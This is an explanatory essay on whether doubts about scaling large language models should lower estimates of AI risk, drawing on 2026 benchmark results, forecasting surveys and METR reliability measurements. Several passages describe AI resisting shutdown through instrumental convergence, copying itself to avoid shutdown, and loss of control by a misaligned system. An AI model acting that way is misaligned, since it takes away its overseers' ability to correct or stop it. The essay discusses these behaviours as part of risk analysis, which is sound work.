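# Why skepticism about scaling need not imply lower AI risk

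## What do skeptics of scaling claim, and which dangers are at issue?

Scaling means improving AI models mainly by using more computation, more data and larger networks. It has driven much of the progress in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, which first learn to predict text and then go through further training. A skeptic of scaling doubts that it will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can learn and do any intellectual work a person can. Many people find that doubt reassuring, because they assume that if scaling won't lead to AGI, the danger must be small or a long way off. Whether they are right depends on which doubt the skeptic has and which harm they fear, and people conflate several of each.

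### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements. Researchers train a series of models, each larger than the last, and record how well each one predicts text it has not seen. Their yardstick is the loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving a low probability to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that actually comes next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls as a power of the computation C spent on training:

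L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α about 0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to the data. Because the exponent is small, ten times the computation cuts the loss by only about 11%, and another 11% cut requires another tenfold increase. The loss followed similar curves as network size or the amount of data increased, so long as neither of the other two quantities ran short.

The scaling law predicts only the loss. The scaling hypothesis is the bet that a lower loss brings ability at tasks people care about, and that enough such ability adds up to artificial general intelligence. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, was sure enough of this in May 2022 to declare the game over. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Gary Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, quotes him as an example of the mood. Marcus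 objects that predicting words is a poor proxy for comprehension. He adds that the scaling curves are observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and may stop holding. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said much the same about the curves in late 2024.

The meaning of "scaling" has broadened since Kaplan's paper. Developers now also use more computation when a model answers, letting it reason at length first, and they train that reasoning by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial under a reward signal. Marcus conceded in 2025 that this would help for a while on some problems. ARC Prize (2025), a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, went much further and ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs. If that ranking is right, part of the recent progress supports skeptics who said that scale alone would not be enough. But if skeptics relabel each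 successful training method as "not scaling", their claim becomes impossible to disprove.

### Four claims that come apart

Most skeptics agree that language models will not become AGI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AGI requires a learning algorithm like the brain's, one that keeps learning while in use and builds new understanding from little experience. He expects capability to jump suddenly once such an algorithm is discovered. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AGI requires a world model, a simulator learned from video and other sensory input that lets a machine predict the results of its actions.

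Neither position implies that progress is about to slow. LeCun ridiculed the idea of a wall when Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, yet within months he set out his alternative to current methods in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that AGI still needed new ideas, but in the same passage it expected AI reasoning to advance further in 2026. A technology can improve for years before it reaches a limit short of AGI, and that limit may still be high.

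Marcus is the main proponent of the claim that progress will soon slow. In February 2025, his evidence included Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it had fifteen times the computation of its predecessor, yet it still invented facts, including an earthquake in Montana. A looser version of the claim, often repeated as a slogan, is that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts this but denies that it can be used to predict when progress will slow. He cites a Wharton team that fitted curves to a graph of AI capabilities in early 2026 and forecast a levelling-off; the next model to appear did not fit the forecast. He argues that people who predict a plateau should explain what will cause it.

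Even if scaling does plateau, AGI might still be close, because a different method could take over. In Alexander's own example of flattening, the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets, with each new one taking over when the last had reached its limit. But a successor isn't guaranteed, and the ramjet never got one because nobody wanted to pay for it. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus says a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more."

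The claim that AGI is far off is therefore a separate one, and the prominent skeptics hold it less firmly than their reputation suggests. Marcus called AGI increasingly unlikely "at least in the near term." François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, is often quoted as saying that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the line as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. Chollet was comparing the present with a history in which researchers had pursued a wider range of approaches, and he gave no date for AGI. The ability he finds missing is efficiency at acquiring new skills, which means working out an unfamiliar problem on the spot instead of drawing on stored knowledge.

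A system can be far from AGI and still be reliable, like a chess program that consistently beats every human player. The claim that present systems are unreliable therefore needs separate evidence, and the oldest comes from Marcus. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to produce a final 1. He concluded that such networks interpolate between examples and do not learn the rule behind them. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, although he tells Hoffmann that this is only part of what is needed.

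To conclude from today's unreliability that language models can never become AGI, one must also assume that the errors come from the architecture and would persist through any amount of further training. Marcus accepts this assumption, his opponents reject it, and most of the factual dispute is about whether it is true. A good deal of evidence on the question has appeared in 2026.

### The benchmark record of 2026

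The most telling test came from the skeptics themselves. In January 2026 ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), described frontier AI reasoning as still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reasoned well on material their training had covered. Two months later the organization released a benchmark meant to exclude the help of such knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes abstract, turn-based games in which a system gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, model how the game works and plan. The games involve no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Chollet said in advance that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

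Scores improved rapidly. The best frontier model scored 0.50% at the release in March (0.51% according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on July 24 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, so it is not the percentage of games solved. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

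A higher score for Astra, 99.9%, was more widely reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%; the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The 99.9% is still a legitimate result, because preserving reasoning between moves is ordinary memory and gives the model no hints about any particular game.

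Harnesses built for particular tasks deserve more suspicion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues later built a more general harness that makes a model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with models older than Astra, which ARC Prize has not verified. Astra did something similar unprompted, inventing a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. Marcus could fairly say that symbols turned out to be necessary, though his opponents could reply that a trained language model came up with them by itself.

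Mathematics scores also rose. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models. This result challenges Marcus's view less than the puzzle scores do, because he had already singled out mathematics and coding as fields where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data.

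Newer models now score at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name a harness, but its GPT-6 entry matches the Provider Adapter result, so the new scores should be compared with the 99.9%, not the 62.7%. Scores on harder tests are still rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the older model 59.3%, which puts the new one at about 64.5%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a software benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in Anthropic's own evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*.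 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rates GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 as equal on Epoch's general capability index.

The claim that progress would soon slow has held up worst. Progress did not stall in 2025 or 2026, whatever one calls the methods behind it. The thesis about knowledge coverage also looks weaker after results on a test its proponents designed. ARC Prize concedes that it was also wrong to expect machines to remain less efficient than people. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

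Whether language models can become AGI remains open, partly because the two sides define it differently. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessed that people might one day see the model as marking AGI's creation. ARC Prize declines to call it AGI because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers are harsher, saying Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 62.7% score, which came from a minimal interface common to all developers.

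A better objection is that Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below that predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who designed the games, thinks the pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answers that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. ARC Prize's efficiency score cannot settle the question, because it counts the actions a model takes during the test but not the experience used to train it. The evidence from 2026 therefore does little to weaken Byrnes's complaint about how much data language models need.

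The same record removes one argument that AGI is far off, namely that progress would stall, but it does not show when AGI will arrive. Average scores are also weak evidence of reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds at a given kind of task.

### Three kinds of danger

The term "risk" also covers different dangers. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails at a task it was given. Even a quite weak system can cause one, provided people have connected it to something important, such as a hospital's drug orders or a power grid, and nobody catches the error in time.

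In deliberate misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The system may work exactly as its user wishes. It needs enough skill in only one dangerous field and can be mediocre in the rest. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra skilled enough at hacking to pose this danger. Business Standard reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's browser, and that OpenAI restricts the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

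Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and is too capable for them to correct or shut down. A misaligned system is a minor problem if anyone can switch it off. If a very capable system does what people intend, the danger is misuse instead. Most writing about superintelligence, AI far better than people at figuring things out in nearly every field, concerns loss of control.

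These dangers overlap in practice. If a program breaks into a computer because its operator described a task carelessly, that is both an accident and a partial loss of control. The dangers can also be classed by severity. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the order of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Any of the three dangers could in principle be catastrophic. Doubts about AGI bear most directly on loss of control, because it is the only one defined as involving great general ability. Doubts about reliability are a reason to worry more about accidents.

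## If scaling stalls, does it follow that the risk is low?

Even if language models can never become AGI, that alone doesn't show that the risk from AI is low. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes a popular objection to worries about AI, which holds that language models can never be AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm (a basic way of building AI, with its own learning algorithm), and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. Some experts also doubt that the current approach can lead to AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

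### Two premises that usually go unstated

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Scaling present methods will not produce AGI.
2. No other method will produce AGI soon.
3. Only AGI could cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore AI will not cause a catastrophe soon.

This argument is valid, but people who use it tend to state the first premise and go straight to the conclusion. The two premises they skip need their own evidence, because nothing about scaling laws supports either one.

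Several prominent skeptics of scaling are working on other routes to AGI, so it is odd for a skeptic to assume that only scaling could produce it soon. In June 2024 Chollet told the physicist Sean Carroll, on the podcast Mindscape, that the entire point of his ARC competition was to get people to produce the new ideas AGI requires. If the competition succeeds, AGI arrives sooner. Alexander argues that even someone who expects AGI to need an advance as big as the language model should allow a 25% chance of that advance within three years. The worry about AI also predates language models. In *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an online discussion of Chollet's views, one commenter points out that plenty of people were calling for work on existential risk before the current paradigm was prominent.

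The claim that only AGI is dangerous leaves out accidents and misuse. One of Field's respondents doubted that neural techniques could ever produce AGI, but said people could "definitely" deploy AI tools where they don't belong, for example by having a neural network directly control a vehicle. The same reasoning applies to a power grid, where a failure could be catastrophic in a way that a car crash is not.

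Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the risk is low in the near future. Someone who claims that the risk is low overall must also argue that a later AGI would be safer or that harm several decades away matters little.

### How far the risk moves

A simple formula shows how much doubt about scaling should change an estimate of the risk. Choose a period, such as the years to 2100. Let p be the chance that scaling is enough to produce AGI in that time, r₁ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and r₀ the risk if it isn't. The total risk is the average of r₁ and r₀, weighted by how likely each case is:

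risk = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀

If a skeptic wins the argument about scaling, p falls. The table shows the effect of lowering p from 0.7 to 0.1 when r₁ is 10%. All of these numbers are invented.

| r₀ | Risk at p = 0.7 | Risk at p = 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 1.9% | −5.4 points |
| 8% | 9.4% | 8.2% | −1.2 points |
| 12% | 10.6% | 11.8% | +1.2 points |

The change in estimated risk always equals the change in p multiplied by the gap between r₁ and r₀, so skepticism about scaling lowers the estimate only to the extent that r₁ exceeds r₀. Becoming skeptical cuts the estimate by about three quarters when r₀ is 1%, but by only about an eighth when r₀ is 8%. If the world without successful scaling is the more dangerous one, as in the bottom row, a skeptic should worry more than an enthusiast.

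The unstated premises are really claims about r₀. If scaling fails, a catastrophe could still come from systems short of AGI, with some probability n. Or another method could produce AGI within the period, with probability q, and that AGI could then cause a catastrophe, with probability s. For small risks,

r₀ ≈ n + q·s

If n is 3%, q is 50% and s is 10%, which are again invented numbers, r₀ is 8%. With the same s, cutting n to 0.5% and q to 5% would lower r₀ to 1%. Assuming that only AGI is dangerous sets n to zero, and assuming that only scaling can produce AGI soon sets q to zero. One can also get a low r₀ by arguing that the successor would be safe, which makes s small. LeCun makes this argument when he says that his proposed design would be controllable.

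How low the risk is depends on the period considered. A new method may well not appear in the next five years, but that is a weak reason to expect none by 2100. A skeptic can therefore be right that the risk is low for now and still underestimate it over the century.

Holding r₁ and r₀ fixed while p falls is also a simplification. Suppose researchers discover that language models make errors that no amount of training removes. That would be evidence against scaling, so p would fall. But if companies kept connecting those models to important systems, n would rise. The same discovery would push the total risk in both directions.

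### Why LeCun, Chollet and Brooks expect little danger

LeCun's p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is among the lowest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of existential risk and economic growth, lists him at a "confident 0%", compared with about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The study takes these figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI and calls them guesstimates. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun puts the number below 1%.

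LeCun made his case before ChatGPT existed. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because evolution gave humans both. Machines have no such history, so on their view a machine would not want to take over unless someone built that desire into it. This argument is about motives, so it would apply equally to an AGI made by scaling.

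When Carroll suggested on Mindscape that he would not give a large probability to AI taking over the world, Chollet agreed, first because AGI doesn't exist and nothing available today would lead to it. He then said that he would be unworried even if there were a promising route to AGI. He compares intelligence to finding a path across a map, which still requires someone to choose the destination. To make a dangerous machine, he argues, engineers would have to add senses, the ability to act without people in between, values of its own and the freedom to set goals unsupervised. He thinks that combination would be dangerous even without intelligence. He accepts that people could use AGI for bad purposes, as they can use an energy source to make a bomb.

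The usual reply is that engineers may add dangerous features such as autonomy for ordinary commercial reasons, because a system that acts by itself saves its owner work. The system wouldn't need strange values to be dangerous. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. A machine with a harmless assignment could resist shutdown simply because it can't finish the assignment once it is off. Chollet's distinction between intelligence and goals is sound, but it is reassuring only if people keep the two apart. ARC-AGI-3 already tests whether systems can work out a goal unaided, though inferring the aim of a game is still far from adopting values of one's own.

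Chollet also told Carroll that planning for the risks of something completely unknown is rather pointless. This may be a good reason to expect early safety work to be wasted, but it is no reason to think the risk is low.

Chollet's claim that nothing available leads to AGI has held up worse than his other grounds. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, also in June 2024, he was asked whether a model that solved 80% of his original ARC puzzles would put us on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," he said, provided that its training had not tried to anticipate the test. The later results on ARC-AGI-3 make his claim harder to defend, although the dispute over training on similar games is about whether that condition was met. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that the era of simply scaling up models is over and that the field is moving toward systems that adapt to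 new problems independently. If he is right, the move away from scaling brings AGI closer.

Chollet's other well-known argument is about the speed of AI progress. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version does so again, and intelligence grows exponentially. Chollet attacked the idea in a 2017 essay and restated his objections about two years later in *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving the brain alone soon exposes a bottleneck elsewhere. His example is Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk, despite his great mind, without a great problem to work on.

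Chollet's main example is science, which already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he says it consumes exponentially growing resources and produces only linear progress. As evidence, he cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years, and the ratings stayed roughly flat. He expects a self-improving AI to face the same diminishing returns, though he calls this an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

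Chollet's model allows faster progress than he suggests. If steady progress requires exponentially growing inputs, then each doubling of the inputs produces about the same amount of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply of human research effort doubles every fifteen years, and that AI researchers could double it every year. Progress would still be linear, but fifteen times as fast. Chollet could answer that experiments and equipment can't double so quickly, and in many sciences they probably can't. His argument is stronger against an overnight explosion than against a rapid climb over several years, and in the same interview he sees no reason why we won't reach human-level intelligence at some point.

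Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, also relies on gradual change. In "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2017), he complained that in frightening scenarios, a superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise just like ours. He expects many less capable machines to come first, and people to adapt as they gain experience with them. He also thinks new technology takes far longer to spread than its inventors imagine. Slow deployment would give people time to notice failures, whatever method produced the machines. It would help less if experience with the earlier machines didn't apply to the dangerous ones.

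These arguments don't depend on scaling failing, apart from Chollet's opening point about the lack of a route to AGI. If intelligence brings no drive to dominate, or if machines improve slowly enough for people to adapt, then r₁ is low as well as r₀, and p hardly matters. LeCun could be wrong about language models and still expect no catastrophe. Someone who shares his doubts about language models but not his view of machine motives has little reason to adopt his estimate of the risk.

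### Do people who expect slower progress also see less risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 participants in April and May 2023 to find out why informed people disagree about AI. Eleven were worried about existential catastrophe and eleven were not. The concerned group were domain experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. The other group was made up of two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The institute calls this second group "skeptics", meaning skeptics of the risk, not of scaling.

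Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' views barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Both groups expected powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Doubt about AGI this century therefore can't explain why the skeptics' estimate of the risk was less than a hundredth of the concerned group's.

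Expectations about speed after that point seem to matter. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant domain. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, major population decline and very low well-being. Many of the skeptics thought the danger was far off rather than nonexistent.

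The groups also differed on whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. News by 2030 of progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either group's estimate of the risk. News about dangerous abilities, such as a system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would do more, but the answer to one of the best questions the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates. The study can't show how common any of these views are, because it had few participants and the institute chose them because they disagreed about risk.

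In a larger survey, Field asked directly about current methods. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The table gives average answers by profession, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

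| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

In Field's survey, safety researchers had the most faith in current methods and were also the most worried, as one would expect if people infer low risk from doubts about those methods. But there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship program, and people may enter the field because they are already worried. Belief in existing paradigms is missing from Field's diagram of the most strongly correlated opinions. That diagram links the view that catastrophic risks are overstated with the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always switch them off. These beliefs are close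 to Chollet's and LeCun's reasons, and are more about whether we can control AI than when it will arrive. The survey's "timelines" can't be used to test the inference, because Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it.

The overall percentages are more useful. Although so few respondents thought existing paradigms could produce AGI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them did not endorse current methods as a route to AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned. "Should be concerned" is a low bar, and 43% also said that such risks are generally overstated. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% thought that AGI is too far away to worry about but that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Unless those respondents were contradicting themselves,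 they had some danger other than AGI in mind.

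## How could an unreliable system cause a catastrophe?

In the spring of 2023, Gary Marcus said that he had begun to worry about AI without changing his mind about language models, which he still considered an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that he was worried about "mediocre AI", software that makes frequent mistakes but has many users and considerable access to the world. He pointed to Adept, a startup that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. He argued that the critical variable is power rather than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access, since even a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

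An unreliable system could cause a catastrophe only if people gave it enough power, such as access to nuclear launch codes. The argument therefore depends on whether people will do that.

It also mixes two dangers. Most of Marcus's concrete scenarios involve misuse by criminals and terrorists. In June 2023 he told the news agency AFP that the threat of extinction might be overblown for now, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*. But he could still imagine someone using AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating to nuclear war.

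Reliability matters in different ways for misuse and accidents. A fraudster who sends a million messages doesn't care if most of them fail, so a 50% success rate can be plenty. The same rate would be useless to an engineer who puts a model in charge of a reactor's cooling pumps, because the model has to work every time.

### From a mistake to a catastrophe

An AI system's mistake does harm only if the system or a person acts on it. The system must therefore have the authority to act itself, for example by moving money or opening a valve, or it must advise someone who follows its recommendations.

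Damage is harder to stop when a system acts quickly. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that flooded the stock market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The program wasn't intelligent, but it had direct access to the market and did the damage before staff could work out what was wrong.

Many copies of a system can also fail at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same AI model to manage drug orders, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, ten hospitals fail per day. If the failures are independent, there is almost no chance of even fifty on the same day. If a single trigger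 makes every copy fail, the average is still ten, but all thousand hospitals fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

People also tend to stop checking a system that rarely fails. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a person whose only job is to watch a machine that nearly always works will lose both attention and skill. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten errors lets one through. If a better model makes only five errors a day, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only half of them, two or three get through.

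The last condition is that nobody can undo the act. A ballistic missile, unlike a bank payment, can't be recalled once it is launched. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system was fast and unreliable, and it informed the decision whether to launch a nuclear strike, which could not be undone. But it had no authority to act by itself, and Petrov didn't trust its output.

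### How far reliability lags behind ability

The most widely quoted measure of how reliable the best current models are is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time humans needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

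METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizon was only about 3 hours. A gap of this size is normal, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

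A commentator, Krishna Kaasyap, then claimed that Mythos's horizon at a 99% success rate was still under five minutes. METR has published no such measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. The five-minute figure can only come from extrapolating far beyond the data.

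The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest way to extend it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through an hour's work then has a 25% chance of getting through two hours, because it has to survive the first hour and then the second. Success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is its half-life:

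chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Setting the chance of success to q and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

T_q = T₅₀ · ln(q) / ln(0.5)

If T₅₀ is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours (16 × 0.322) and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours). Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so 99.9% success would be possible only on tasks shorter than a minute and a half.

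The 80% horizon for Mythos is 3.1 hours, well below the 5.2 hours that a constant failure rate predicts, so its success rate falls sooner than that model implies. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which has a second parameter for steepness. A Weibull curve, a standard way to model how things fail over time, also has two parameters. The table shows what each curve implies if it passes through 50% at 16 hours and, for the two-parameter curves, 80% at 3.1 hours.

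| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 71 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3.1 hours | 29 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |

Kaasyap's figure therefore matches METR's curve. It is still a guess about Mythos, since the 16 hours is only a lower bound and another reasonable curve gives a figure half as large. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports a much larger gap. When Gus Hamilton fitted both curves to METR's data, the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic did. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

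### Does the shortfall come from the models or the tasks?

Ord also dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of Hamilton's fits. The fits suggested that agents are most likely to fail early in a task and less likely to fail as it goes on, which would explain why they succeed less often on short tasks than the simple model predicts.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If a model always failed at 2% of tasks, however short, and never failed at the other 98%, its 99% horizon would be zero. METR points out that a benchmark with enough broken tasks would also give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

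Errors in the recorded human times also distort the curve. If METR has labelled some hard tasks as short, a model that fails them seems to fail at easy work. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that such errors probably push 80% horizons down. For the most capable models, they may also push 50% horizons up, which would further widen the gap between the two horizons.

Running a model several times on the same task helps to separate these explanations. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, two runs on a task will both succeed 50% of the time. If the other has an even chance on every task, both runs will succeed only 25% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) reviews the evidence from repeated runs. In METR's data, the runs in a set all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about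 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis measured the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Ord's model implies that this length should be a quarter of the usual single-run horizon, but it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Much of the unreliability therefore comes from particular tasks that a model fails repeatedly.

Zhao also proves that curves like those METR fits can't show whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In his analysis of the repeated runs, he finds no evidence that it does, and for five leading models in METR's older data the evidence points the other way. But his result rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

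In a public argument over Mythos, the forecaster Peter Wildeford joked that the wall deep learning had finally hit was our ability to measure it. Marcus replied that the measurement problem appears only if one doesn't insist on reliability, and that at 95% reliability the systems wouldn't be close to the limit of what we can measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, answered that the poor results at 95% are an artifact of a particular set of tasks, some of them quick, that models struggle with. He thinks that if a model can do a task at all and developers can check the result, they can usually build a system around the model that does the task very reliably.

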